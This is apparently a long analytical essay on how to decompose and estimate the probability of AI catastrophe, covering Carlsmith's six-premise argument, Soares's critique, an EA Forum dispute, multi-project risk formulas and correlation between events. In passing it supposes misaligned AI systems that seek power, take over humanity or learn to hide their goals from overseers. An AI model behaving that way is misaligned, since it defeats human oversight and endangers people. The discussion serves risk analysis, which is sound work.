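Hoffmann-Kolss proposes to admit a disjunctive factor only if its alternatives share a causal power that matters for the effect in question. "She eats apples or apple products" belongs in the model, because everything it covers can cause a rash in someone with an apple allergy. Eating apples and taking no painkiller have no relevant power in common, so the rule excludes a factor that is present when either occurs. Hoffmann-Kolss connects this rule to Woodward's own requirement that a factor should have unambiguous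 effects.

By this standard, "no alignment method works" can be a good item even though it covers dozens of technical failures, since all of them leave people with a powerful system whose goals they did not choose. "Something goes wrong with AI" is a bad item because it combines misaligned systems, obedient systems used by a murderer, and a war over who builds them first. A remedy for one of these may not help with the other two.

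None of this determines how finely to divide the events. "The research culture is careless" could be counted as one event or as a thousand decisions by a thousand people. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) argues that Woodward's original account doesn't constrain the choice of variables well enough to settle such questions. The account either fails to prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or recommends explanations that are too abstract. Interventions can show that an item is badly chosen, but they don't determine a single best list.

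### Judging one event without the others

Soares worried that multiplying six moderate probabilities tends to give about 1 in 64, whatever the subject. Carlsmith replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that arguments have a "true conjunctiveness", and that a good formulation brings out all of it and no more.

His example is a prediction that, next New Year's Day, you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He says you should separate the parts of this prediction and estimate them more or less independently. An over-specific forecast of how some technology will develop in the next five years may be conjunctive in the same way, only less obviously. So it doesn't help to tell people never to break an argument into many stages, or always to look for disjunctions. They need what he calls a discriminating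 taste for where an argument naturally divides.

Even the events in the lightning example aren't perfectly independent. Carlsmith adds that if you did win the lottery just before New Year, you should start to suspect that whoever made the prediction had some uncanny foresight or power, and worry more about sharks. A lottery draw has no effect on sharks or storms, but one person forecast all three events, so learning that the first came true is evidence about the forecaster. Carlsmith also gives the more ordinary case of a chief executive who describes a very detailed plan for a company's success. The details are correlated because the executive could identify them in advance and can push for all of them.

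Events that don't cause one another can thus still be evidence about one another. Carlsmith thinks this is true of his own subject. The difficulty of alignment itself seems to have little to do with when powerful AI arrives or how well civilisation responds, but an estimator might connect them through a hypothesis such as "Eliezer [Yudkowsky] is right about stuff". He sketches an alternative argument with two parts, that AGI arrives by 2070 and that the people at Yudkowsky's institute who then expect catastrophe are right. A reader can judge the second part by looking at those people's reasoning and record, but no one can intervene on it. Estimating a probability and choosing policies may therefore require different lists of events.

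Carlsmith addresses hidden connections by making the underlying factor a premise. If Donald Trump's chance of winning a nomination depends mainly on whether he is a very effective campaigner, an analyst should ask about that directly. The analyst also has to allow for cases in which he wins without being a very effective campaigner, so the new argument needs an "or" as well as an "and".

The journey on two trains shows what this does to a list. The earlier figures, 80% for each train and 72% for the trip, come out exactly if it snows on a third of days, if nothing ever goes wrong without snow, and if each train manages 40% of snowy days independently of the other. With snow as an event in its own right, the trip succeeds if there is no snow, or if there is snow and both trains cope:

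2/3 + 1/3 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.72.

The old list was a conjunction of two events that a traveller could not judge separately. The new list is a disjunction, and the traveller can check each part against the weather forecast or the railway's record on snowy days. Both are equally valid as logical descriptions of the journey, but the second is easier to estimate well and draws attention to the usefulness of snowploughs.

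Carlsmith's main candidates for such a factor in the case of catastrophe are that take-off is fast or concentrated, that civilisation is generally incompetent, and that Yudkowsky's overall view is correct. He also said he wanted to try versions of the argument built around factors like these, in which catastrophe remains fairly probable even when a factor is absent. That would make the argument partly disjunctive without changing its subject.

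### Natural joints or useful categories

Soares agreed that some arguments are naturally conjunctive and others disjunctive, but he thought Carlsmith had misclassified this one. He objected that breaking survival down as a disjunction makes its probability far too high unless the estimator is unusually good at making the later conditional probabilities extreme. Carlsmith thought that the argument for catastrophe fundamentally has at least two stages, since AI has to arrive and people have to die as a result, and that three is close to the minimum. He defended this in their exchange by saying that reasonable people can have largely unrelated doubts about each of the three claims.

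That defence suggests that "true conjunctiveness" is most plausibly a description of the doubts people have. It cannot be a property of the event, because any event can be split into as many parts as one likes, as with the coin and the die. Someone can be sure that AGI is coming and doubt that alignment is hard, or the reverse, and evidence that settles one doubt may not affect the other. Two people may also have different numbers of separate doubts about the same argument without either necessarily being mistaken.

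Cappelen and colleagues claim much less for their own categories. They describe their four survival stories as "conceptual engineering", meaning a proposed way of dividing up possible futures that helps to explain them and guide action. They don't regard the division as uniquely correct or "metaphysically privileged", and they expect later work to refine or add to it. They likewise see no pre-existing right answer to whether "existential risk" should include a future in which people live on for millennia in misery, only definitions that serve some purposes better than others.

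For example, they separate technical and cultural plateaus, but the two could be merged into a single story in which AI never becomes extremely powerful. The moderate optimist, who gives each of the four original stories a 50% chance, would give the merged story a 75% chance, and the risk would still be 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%. They keep the stories apart because a government can work towards a ban, but no one can create a scientific barrier through legislation.

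The two positions are close, because whether a category is useful depends on facts about causes and evidence, and Carlsmith uses the same facts to look for natural divisions between events. They differ only when someone treats the number of steps as a reason for belief, as in "this needs six things to go wrong, so it probably won't happen". That argument works only if six is the real number of steps and not just a convenient one, so anyone who makes it has to defend the stronger view, that the divisions are real. The weaker view, that they are useful, is enough for calculating a risk as long as the conditional probabilities are right.

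### Failures and alternatives as causes

One could also privilege one form by saying that only positive events are real causes. A sceptic could then insist that catastrophe is an event and survival is only its absence. A pessimist could reply that survival is an achievement, and catastrophe is what follows if nobody solves the problem in time. "Nobody solves it in time" is a negation, and its opposite, "this team solves it, or that one does, or another", is a disjunction. If negations and disjunctions could not be causes, one side's list would describe nothing real.

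Ordinary speech is permissive about what counts as a cause. *Specificity and Redundant Causation* gives the example that Mozart did not finish his Requiem because he died in 1791. "Mozart died in 1791" works as a cause even though it leaves open the day he died. The paper argues that true causal claims can name absences as causes, and perhaps disjunctive things too, even where it is hard to find a particular event that corresponds to them.

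In *Disjunctive causes* (2006), Sartorio makes the stronger claim that some causes really are disjunctive. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who developed a widely used formal definition of what caused a given event, considered allowing such causes but decided against it because, they held, there are "no truly disjunctive causes once all the relevant facts are known". Günther, in *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models*, finds Sartorio's argument convincing and extends Halpern and Pearl's framework to allow disjunctive causes.

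The following example shows why someone might want disjunctive causes. On a snowy day, a traveller's first train is late and the connection is cancelled, so the traveller never arrives. Neither failure made a difference by itself, because a punctual first train would still have met no connection, and a traveller on the late train would have missed the connection even if it had run. But it did make a difference that at least one train failed, since the traveller would have arrived if neither had. A defender of Halpern and Pearl can reply that each failure was still a cause, because it would have made a difference on a day when the other train was fine, and that once we know both trains failed, the "or" adds no information.

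The reply may be right about the past, but a risk estimate concerns the future, where some of the relevant facts are unknown. If a team eventually solves alignment, historians will be able to name that team and won't need the disjunction. Until then, an estimator needs the probability that at least one team solves alignment, whether or not philosophers would call that event a cause. The dispute gives neither side a reason to remove negations or disjunctions from the other's list.

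When several safeguards are all necessary and several are missing, repairing only one may achieve nothing. An official who sees that the repair made no difference might wrongly conclude that the safeguard was unimportant.

### A disputed disjunction on the EA Forum

These questions came up in practice in 2023, after the EA Forum post *P(doom|AGI) is high* claimed that disjunctive reasoning should be the main approach to AI risk. The post put the probability of catastrophe, given AGI, at about 90%, and attributed nearly all of the remaining 10% to exotic possibilities that no one should rely on, such as our living in a simulation.

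The argument starts from four unsolved problems: specifying the right goal for an AI (outer alignment), getting the AI to adopt that goal (inner alignment), preventing misuse, and coordinating a world with many powerful AIs or developers. An approach that makes progress on one or two leaves the rest unsolved, and against a superhuman AI every solution has to be watertight. The author therefore treats catastrophe as the default, found the 1–10% estimates of many effective altruists baffling, and offered up to $1,000 for a detailed technical argument for a figure that low.

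One critic replied that it was unclear what the disjuncts were supposed to be. The critic argued that a disjunctive case for catastrophe has to show that each listed failure is plausible, and that each would make catastrophe highly likely even if everything else went well. The post had argued for neither. The critic also thought it was unfair to demand technical arguments from only one side, since nobody has a detailed technical argument for a figure above 10% either.

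To show how much such a case requires, the critic rewrote Soares's three illustrative conditions for survival as three ways to die: less than 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that isn't fairly easy, or a research culture that isn't competent. For the first to be enough by itself, humanity would probably have to die out even if alignment were fairly easy and a competent research community were working on it. According to the critic, that takes several further assumptions:

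- competent researchers would fail to solve a fairly easy problem within 20 years;
- future AI systems would, almost certainly, not care at all about human survival;
- their goals would be broad enough to make them seek power ruthlessly, and not merely to a moderate degree.

The second and third ways to die need similar support, so the disjunctive case rests on a conjunction of assumptions. The critic suspected that people find those assumptions natural only if they already expect catastrophe. If so, the disjunctive form adds no independent support for that expectation.

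The author replied that the 20-year figure was beside the point, because there might be only two years, and asked whether the critic's argument would still hold then. The author also thought it obvious that none of the four problems was close to being solved, and that existing models were safe only because they were weak. Since the four problems were disjuncts, the author argued, a critic would have to rebut all of them. The author did not think doom was inevitable, and hoped that people would stop AGI from being built.

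The reply about two years has some merit. A competent community is much more likely to fail with two years to prepare than with 20, so the shorter deadline comes closer to being fatal by itself. But it is also a different and less probable event, since every future with under two years to prepare is also one with under 20. Making an item more extreme generally brings it closer to being sufficient but makes it less likely to occur, and a disjunctive argument needs items that are both sufficient and likely.

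The other reply doesn't answer the critic's point. A problem that is unsolved today may be solved before it matters, and leaving it unsolved may not be enough to cause catastrophe. A critic has to defeat every disjunct only once someone has shown that each is sufficient. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four problems has a 70% chance of remaining unsolved, independently of the others. If any one unsolved problem guarantees catastrophe, the risk is 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99%. If each unsolved problem leads to catastrophe only 30% of the time, again independently, then each contributes a 21% chance, and the risk is 1 − 0.79⁴, or 61%.

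Another commenter listed assumptions of a different kind, including that there is a sharp boundary between AGI and weaker systems, so that early systems give too little warning, and that competition among many AIs won't hold each of them in check. The author replied that the warnings were already arriving and that people had to act on them, and that a world in which competing AIs did all the work and few humans existed would also count as a kind of doom. With that last answer, the author defended the estimate by widening the outcome. The original post had already offered several definitions, from the loss of most of humanity's potential, through the death of everyone, to the death of over 10% of people and the end of civilisation as we know it. Misuse alone could bring about the last of these much more easily than the death of everyone, so whether misuse is a sufficient disjunct depends on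 which definition the author means.

### Refuting one item

A removal test can reveal disagreements like this one. The estimator supposes that one item on a list has been refuted, estimates the whole risk again from scratch, and compares the result with the figure that the list's arithmetic gives.

The items made with a coin fail at once. Refuting "catastrophe or heads" requires establishing that there will be no catastrophe, so the item can't be tested before the outcome is known. "Catastrophe and heads" is easier to refute, since the coin only has to land tails. But crossing it off leaves the risk at 5%, not the 2.5% one might expect, because the coin toss is not evidence about AI. The whole 5% now falls under "catastrophe and tails", so the item we crossed off never described a separate route to catastrophe.

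Carlsmith's premises are more like real requirements, since he would be much less worried if any one of them were false. We can also reverse the test by treating one premise as certain and keeping his other conditional probabilities. His total of 5.1% then rises to 12.8% for either the premise that alignment is much harder or the premise that power-seeking grows until it disempowers humanity. It rises to 7.9% for feasibility, 6.4% for incentives and only 5.4% for the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. His argument needs all six premises, but research on the last could hardly raise his estimate.

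A revealing test of the four problems in *P(doom|AGI) is high* is to suppose that people have solved three and estimate the probability of catastrophe from the fourth. If the author still expects catastrophe with a probability of about 90% when outer alignment, inner alignment and coordination are solved and only misuse is left, the disjunction is genuine, and the author needs to argue for the risk from misuse in particular. If the estimate drops to 30%, most of the risk came from failures in combination, and "any one is enough" was the wrong description. Repeating the test for each problem would give the author and the critic four specific probabilities to disagree about.

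The reason for the imagined refutation also matters. Suppose researchers discover that ordinary training doesn't align AI systems. If the reason is a technical quirk of one training method, Bentham's Bulldog could keep his 70% chance that other methods will work. If the reason is that the systems have learned to hide their goals, he should lower that figure, and also his 60% chance that people would catch the systems misbehaving in time. When different explanations for the same failure change the total by very different amounts, the estimator should split the item by explanation and give each part its own probability.

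## Choosing between one project and all projects over time

An estimate can cover one AI project or every project that people will ever run. One project causes catastrophe only if several things go wrong with it, so the estimate for that project is a conjunction of those things. Only one project has to cause catastrophe for catastrophe to happen, so the estimate for all projects is a disjunction over them.

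This is the main argument of *AI doom is not only disjunctive*. According to the essay, at least four things must happen for an AGI project to cause catastrophe directly. The author estimates the probability of each for the first AGI project, assuming the previous ones have happened, and gives a second, more pessimistic set of estimates that a fairly small amount of new evidence might justify.

| Condition | Author's figure | Pessimistic figure |
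|---|---|---|
| The AGI pursues goals in a way that would give it a reason to take over if misaligned | 35% | 65% |
| Its developers fail to align it | 25% | 85% |
| It gains access to real-world resources anyway | 75% | 85% |
| It is powerful enough to cause catastrophe, alone or together with existing AI systems | 80% | 95% |
| All four | 5.25% | about 45% |

On either set of figures, humanity will probably survive the first project. But the author puts the overall risk at about 25%, because people are likely to build many AGIs and must avoid catastrophe with every one. Nearly four-fifths of that risk comes from projects after the first. The author concludes that researchers need alignment methods that keep working as systems become more powerful, and that governments and developers should limit the spread of the technology.

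If the four conditions are A₁, B₁, C₁ and D₁ for the first project, A₂, B₂, C₂ and D₂ for the second, and so on, then catastrophe is "(A₁ and B₁ and C₁ and D₁) or (A₂ and B₂ and C₂ and D₂) or …", which is in disjunctive normal form. By De Morgan's laws, humanity survives only if every project fails to meet at least one of its four conditions. A sceptic can correctly stress that a project must meet all four conditions to cause catastrophe, and a pessimist can correctly stress that there are many projects and any one of them could do so.

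### The repeated-trials formula

Let p be the probability that a project causes catastrophe if all earlier projects have been safe, and suppose that p is the same for every project. The first project is safe with probability 1 − p. By the chain rule, the first two are both safe with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the first n are all safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one of them causes catastrophe is therefore

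1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Ten independent projects with a 5.25% risk each give a combined risk of 1 − 0.9475¹⁰, or about 42%. Five give 24%, so the author's overall figure of 25% corresponds to slightly more than five independent projects. At the pessimistic figure of 45% each, three projects give 83%.

The author expects far more than five AGIs. The overall risk estimate is still only 25% because the author expects their outcomes to be highly correlated and the risk from each to fall.

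As with any list, the number of projects is partly the analyst's choice. An analyst who counts two successive versions of one system as two projects has to lower the risk per project from 5.25% to about 2.7% to keep the total risk the same.

### How one project affects the next

Developers often use the same methods, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that shared models and common dependencies can produce correlated errors. In the extreme case where ten projects would either all be safe or all cause catastrophe, the total risk stays at 5.25%.

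A safe project can also be evidence about the others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy, in which case no project is dangerous, and a 50% chance that it is hard, in which case each project carries a 10.5% risk. The first project still has a 5.25% risk, but the total risk from ten projects is 34%, instead of the 42% it would be if their risks were independent. Each safe project makes it more likely that alignment is easy, so the estimated risk of the next one falls even if developers have learned nothing about how to make it safer.

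Later projects will probably learn something from earlier ones. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* predicts that practice and help from aligned AGIs will improve both alignment and monitoring. Aligned systems may also be able to fight off misaligned ones. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, includes the first of these effects in an economic model where a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stands to gain. In the model's baseline, a year of safety research multiplies the danger at every later level of capability by about 0.36.

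Other projects can also make a given project more dangerous. In Gan's model, labs compete for a commercial prize, and each one speeds up when it has more rivals. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Racing causes all of this increase, because in this version of the model extra labs add no danger if every lab's speed stays the same. The percentages describe a scenario and aren't forecasts, since Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group. But they show why estimating p for one project and then raising only n can be wrong.

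Using an average p can also be misleading. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. If nine projects each carry a 1% risk and a tenth carries a 40% risk, all independently, the total risk is 45%. Without the tenth, it would be under 9%. Harms similarly argues that even if the vast majority of individual systems are aligned, a single rogue with a powerful enough weapon might be able to take over.

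### When the risk keeps falling

If p stays the same, the total risk approaches 100% as the number of projects grows, but it needn't if p falls. If p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are the risks of each project, given that all earlier ones were safe, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …, whether or not the projects are independent.

Suppose the first project has a 5.25% risk and each later one has a fifth less risk than the one before (4.2%, 3.36% and so on). Even if the series never ends, these risks add up to 5.25% ÷ 0.2 = 26.25%. The total risk stays below that, because the probability that at least one event occurs can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. Multiplying the chances of survival gives a more exact total risk of 23.4%.

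The table compares this series with a constant risk and with one that falls more slowly, where the second project has half the risk of the first, the third has a third of it, and so on.

| Number of projects | Constant risk | Falls by a fifth each time | Falls to a half, a third, a quarter… |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25% | 5.25% | 5.25% |
| 10 | 41.7% | 21.2% | 14.4% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 23.4% | 24.0% |
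| 1,000 | almost 100% | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 23.4% | 100% |

In the last column, the risk of each project falls towards zero, but catastrophe is still eventually certain because the risks add up to infinity. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the same condition for risk that accumulates continuously. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the cumulative risk is finite, and a risk that falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, falls too slowly. This result matters less over realistic periods, because the slowly falling series would need almost 300,000 projects to reach a 50% chance of catastrophe.

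The arithmetic gives no reason to expect the risk to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that richer societies will sacrifice more consumption for safety. In one illustration covering all human-made existential risk, the danger is 0.1% a year today, rises for about 25 years and then declines, which leaves a 65% chance of surviving it for ever. This depends on good policy and on extra consumption losing its value quickly enough as people get richer. They acknowledge an objection by the philosopher Thorstad in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). He argues that people have mostly asserted that today's danger is temporary, without defending the claim strongly. For AI, an estimator who relies on a falling series should be able to say what will make later projects safer, and why that will outweigh the spread of the technology to more developers.

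### A small number for every year

Harms gives an example with years instead of projects. Someone estimates the chance that humanity survives superintelligence over the next century by judging one year at a time. They know nothing in particular about 2093, so they decide that a 99% chance of surviving that year seems reasonable. If every year gets the same figure, the chance of surviving the century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and the chance of catastrophe is 63%.

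Harms uses the example to criticise estimators who rely on a general impression when judging one stage of a long argument. The 63% comes entirely from a number that nobody examined. At 99.9% a year, the risk over the century would be under 10%, and at 99.99% it would be 1%. Someone with no specific knowledge of 2093 has no good way to choose between these figures.

The length of the period matters just as much. An estimator who gives each decade a 99% chance of survival gets a total risk of just under 10% over a century, while one who gives each month the same chance gets near-certain catastrophe. An estimator can also start from a 10% risk over the century, work out that this requires an average survival chance of about 99.9% per year, and ask whether there is evidence for that figure.

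In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the decision whether to use AI at all depends on a similarly small number. In the paper's economic model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction. Jones tries two values for this risk, 1% and 2%, which he calls "completely made up". In the model, society should keep using AI as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value is about 6 in the United States today. With a 1% risk the ratio is 10, so society should continue until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. With a 2% risk the ratio is only 5, so it should stop immediately. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's welfare, continuing at 1% means using AI for 40 years and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction.

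These calculations assume that each passing year adds risk, which may be wrong for AI. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* distinguishes state risks, which grow with the time spent in a dangerous situation, from step risks, which come from moving to a new one. An asteroid strike is a state risk because every extra year makes one more likely. The entry suggests that AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. If so, a year in which nobody builds a more powerful system adds little danger, and the estimator should count new systems instead of years. But systems already in use can also be dangerous, and Gan's baseline divides the risk equally between having a system of a given capability and training a stronger one.

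### How to reach a state in which the risk stays low

In reviewing Carlsmith's report, the forecaster Eli Lifland raised the further objection that its premises lead readers to imagine one AI system, or one set of systems, and ask how likely it is to disempower humanity. The premises actually cover all systems built by 2070, since the fourth requires only that *some* deployed systems do great damage. Lifland thought the better question was how likely humanity is to reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers it. He argued that reaching that state may be hard enough to justify very high probabilities for some of Carlsmith's premises, which people avoid giving because they seem overconfident. His own figures for the six premises multiply to 30%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%.

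Lifland compared the problem to a board game, where players often aim for a position from which they are confident of winning. For AI, one such position might combine an agreement among the major developers to slow down, less capable but aligned systems that watch for dangerous ones, and much more alignment research.

Carlsmith replied that asking about the best possible future is too broad, because it includes misuse of aligned AI, mediocre outcomes and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that it matters whether humanity reaches a state where no one deploys a system that disempowers it. Lifland accepted that other risks were outside the report's scope, but thought the report still had to consider which states are stable enough to prevent catastrophe. The two positions are compatible if the goal is only that AI risk becomes low and stays low. *what is existential security*, a summary of ideas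 from the philosopher Toby Ord, describes this goal in nearly the same words for existential risk in general. It adds that a small constant risk can be acceptable if the future is finite. For example, a risk of one in 100 trillion each year adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years.

A simple model shows how the goal changes the calculation. Suppose each project has a probability p of causing catastrophe and, if it doesn't, a probability g of bringing humanity to a state with no further risk. Otherwise humanity faces another project with the same odds. If x is the total probability of catastrophe, then

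x = p + (1 − p)(1 − g)x, so x = p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − g)].

With p at 5.25% and g at one in six, x is 25%, the same as the overall estimate in *AI doom is not only disjunctive*. Halving the risk of each project lowers the total to about 14%, and so does doubling g to one in three. If g is zero, any p above zero makes catastrophe certain in the long run, unless p keeps falling. The list should therefore include the events that determine g as well as the failures of individual projects.

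Casper, in *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI*, suggests what those events might be. TAI is transformative AI, and Casper asks what has to be true of whoever controls it for the danger to end:

- they keep out people who would use it to cause havoc;
- they try to bring about a good and lasting future;
- nobody overthrows or corrupts them;
- they solve alignment well enough that their own systems don't cause major risks;
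- society can respond to disasters and survive them.

Casper doesn't treat all five requirements as strictly necessary, but thinks each failure would make lasting danger substantially more likely. Only alignment is clearly also among the four conditions for a single project. If the first AGI is aligned and its developer then publishes everything needed to build another, the project has gone well by the earlier list, but Casper's first requirement has not been met. Stability is also hard to maintain over long periods. Casper observes that the longest-lasting continuous government in history, the Republic of Venice, survived for 1,100 years.

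A temporary measure may help to bring about a safer state without being one itself. According to Semafor, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that the United States and China temporarily pause frontier research so that the industry can build safeguards. On a list that ends at a fixed date, a pause may count as success because it postpones the danger beyond that date, but on Lifland's list it counts only to the extent that it makes a lasting safe state more likely.

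## Estimating how far the events depend on one another

If ten AI projects each carry a 5.25% risk of failure, the risk that at least one fails is about 42% if they are independent, and 5.25% if either all of them fail or none do. Estimates based on lists of requirements are just as sensitive to dependence. An estimator can give every event on a list the right probability and still be wrong about the outcome by a factor of ten, because the separate probabilities don't show how often the events occur together.

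### The range that the separate probabilities allow

Suppose we know the overall probability of each event but not how the events are related. The Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, give the full range of possible answers. For n events with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ:

- The probability that all of them occur is at most the smallest of the p's. It is at least p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or zero if that figure is negative.
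- The probability that at least one occurs is at least the largest of the p's. It is at most their sum, or 1 if the sum is greater than 1.

The lower bound on the probability that all the events occur comes from subtracting the sum of their separate chances of failure from 100%, as in the earlier example of ten conjuncts at 99% each.

The two trains each run as planned on 80% of days, so the bounds put the trip's success rate between 60% and 80%. The rate would be 64% if the trains were independent, and it is 72% in the traveller's record.

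The range widens quickly as the list grows. If five events each have a 50% probability, the probability that all five occur can be anywhere from 0 to 50%, and it is 3.1% if the events are independent. The probability that at least one occurs can be anywhere from 50% to 100%, and it is 96.9% if they are independent.

These bounds apply to overall probabilities. Carlsmith's six figures are conditional, so the chain rule gives a single answer, 5.1%. If the same figures were overall probabilities, they would imply only that the risk is between 0 and 40%. Conditional probabilities narrow the range because they include the estimator's judgement about dependence, which may be poor.

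### One cause behind five events

A simple model shows what those conditional probabilities should look like when events share a cause. Suppose that in half of all possible worlds each of five events has a 90% chance of occurring, and in the other half each has a 10% chance. Within either kind of world, the events are independent. Each event still has an overall probability of 50%, but all five now occur with a probability of

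½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ = 29.5%,

more than nine times the figure for independent events. The chain rule gives the same answer one event at a time.

| Events that have occurred so far | Probability that this is a 90% world | Probability that the next event occurs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 90% | 82% |
| Two | 98.8% | 89% |
| Three | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| Four | 99.98% | 90.0% |

No event in this model causes another, but each one that occurs is evidence about which kind of world we are in, and two are enough to make us nearly certain. An estimator who believed the events had a common cause like this but wrote down 50%, 60%, 60%, 60% and 60% would have allowed for some dependence, but far too little.

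The model is symmetrical, so the probability that none of the five events occurs is also 29.5%. The probability that at least one occurs is therefore 70.5%, down from 96.9%. The next table shows results for different gaps between the two kinds of world. Its second column gives the correlation between any two of the events, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always occur together.

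| Chance of each event in the two kinds of world | Correlation | All five occur | At least one occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 60% and 40% | 0.04 | 4.4% | 95.6% |
| 70% and 30% | 0.16 | 8.5% | 91.5% |
| 80% and 20% | 0.36 | 16.4% | 83.6% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.64 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

### Why dependence favours neither side

Suppose the five events are failures of safeguards, and catastrophe occurs only if all five safeguards fail. Moving from independence to the 90% and 10% model raises the risk from 3% to 29.5%. Now suppose the five events are successes, and humanity survives only if all five occur. The same change raises the chance of survival from 3% to 29.5%, so the risk falls from 97% to 70.5%.

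Positive dependence therefore makes any conjunction, whether of disasters or of successes, more likely than it would be if the events were independent. A sceptic who multiplies overall probabilities of failure gets a risk that is too low, and a pessimist who multiplies overall probabilities of success gets one that is too high. The objection that the events are correlated applies to both sides' lists.

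Events can also make one another less likely. For example, a trillion-dollar accident might frighten governments into banning the most dangerous systems, which would make permanent disempowerment less likely. Such negative dependence lowers the probability of a conjunction, in the extreme case to the bottom of the Fréchet range. An estimator therefore has to work out the direction of the dependence as well as its strength.

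### Soares on general competence

Soares, writing as So8res, accepts that the objection applies to his own list of requirements for survival. He imagines a critic saying that he warned others about multiplying the stages of catastrophe and is now multiplying the stages of survival. He agrees that his requirements depend on humanity's general competence, so solving one problem would be evidence that people could solve the others. The chance of survival is therefore greater than the product of the separate chances. He adds that however many problems he lists, his estimate of survival can't fall below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

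He doesn't find this very reassuring, because he thinks that probability is low. His main evidence is again the response to COVID. He says the US government banned private testing and warned citizens not to use protective equipment. He also suspects that people are most hopeful about the fields they know least, so engineers assume policy is being handled well and policy experts assume the same about engineering.

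A version of the common-cause model makes his position easier to examine. Suppose survival depends on meeting ten requirements, and there is a 5% chance that humanity is competent about AGI. If it is competent, it has a 95% chance of meeting each requirement, and otherwise a 20% chance. The overall chance of meeting each one is then about 24%, and multiplying the ten as if they were independent puts the chance of survival below one in a million. In the model, the chance of survival is 3%, almost all of it from the case where humanity is competent. It would be 12% if the chance of competence were 20%, and 30% if that chance were 50%.

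In this model the ten requirements hardly matter separately, and the dispute is about one number, the chance of competence. That is a real concession, because a long list of requirements looks like much more evidence than a single judgement about human institutions. But Soares's claim about a floor is slightly too strong, because it holds only if competence guarantees that humanity meets every requirement. If a competent humanity had a 95% chance of meeting each one, lengthening the list from ten to twenty would lower the chance of survival from 3% to 1.8%, a far smaller drop than if the requirements were independent.

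Competence may also affect different requirements in opposite directions. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith notes that some of what people call incompetence could reduce the risk, such as instinctive suspicion of new technology, heavy regulation, and fierce reactions to small accidents. A society that overreacts might do badly at alignment research but well at stopping deployment. Treating competence as a single factor would therefore overstate the correlation between the requirements.

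### Dependence in the world and in a person's beliefs

Carlsmith did see one strong link in his list, between great damage and disempowerment. He told Soares that he had been thinking of revising his figure for disempowerment to reflect it. Raising that figure from 40% to 60%, for example, would take his total from 5.1% to 7.7%.

He seems right to doubt that the difficulty of alignment is linked to timelines or to society's response. But whether people *solve* alignment depends on how long they have and how seriously they take it, as well as on how hard it is. An item such as "researchers fail to align the first AGI" can therefore depend on timelines and institutions even if the difficulty of the problem doesn't.

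Unlike a cause such as competence, a shared hypothesis, such as Yudkowsky being broadly right, makes events dependent only through a person's uncertainty. A coin that has either two heads or two tails illustrates this. Someone who hasn't inspected it gives each toss a 50% chance of heads, but becomes certain of every later toss after seeing the first. Someone who has inspected it treats the tosses as independent, because they learn nothing from the first.

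The two kinds of world in the model might differ in how well governments work, which affects what happens, or in whose theory of AI is correct, which affects only what someone who doesn't know the answer should expect. Both differences belong in the estimate, so someone who thinks two events are causally unrelated, as Carlsmith does, may still need conditional probabilities that rise steeply along the list.

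### What the reviewers' numbers can show

Twelve people, including Soares and Lifland, published reviews of Carlsmith's report, and most gave a probability for each of his six premises. In 2023, a writer on LessWrong converted these probabilities to log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false) and calculated the correlation across reviewers for each pair of premises. The correlation was positive for 13 of the 15 pairs. If the sign of each correlation were decided by a coin toss, two or fewer would be negative only 0.4% of the time.

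The writer acknowledges that the test is weak. The 15 correlations all come from the same few people, so they aren't 15 separate pieces of evidence. The calculation also left out one anonymous reviewer and filled in separate figures for some of the stages that Soares had estimated together. But the general pattern doesn't depend only on the most extreme answers. With the same adjustments, the correlation between the alignment and disempowerment answers is 0.93, and it is still 0.68 without Thorstad, who gave those premises 0.1% and 0.5%, and Soares, who was the most pessimistic.

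The writer suggests that broad rules of thumb produce the pattern. For example, someone who expects technology to advance in sudden jumps will tend to think that alignment is hard and that a misaligned system could take over. Someone who thinks commercial incentives usually win will expect companies to build dangerous systems and deploy them carelessly.

None of this directly measures dependence between the events. Each reviewer could think the six premises are independent, and their answers would still be correlated if some reviewers were more pessimistic than others about everything. The correlations matter to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. For that reader, the reviewers are like the different kinds of world in the common-cause model.

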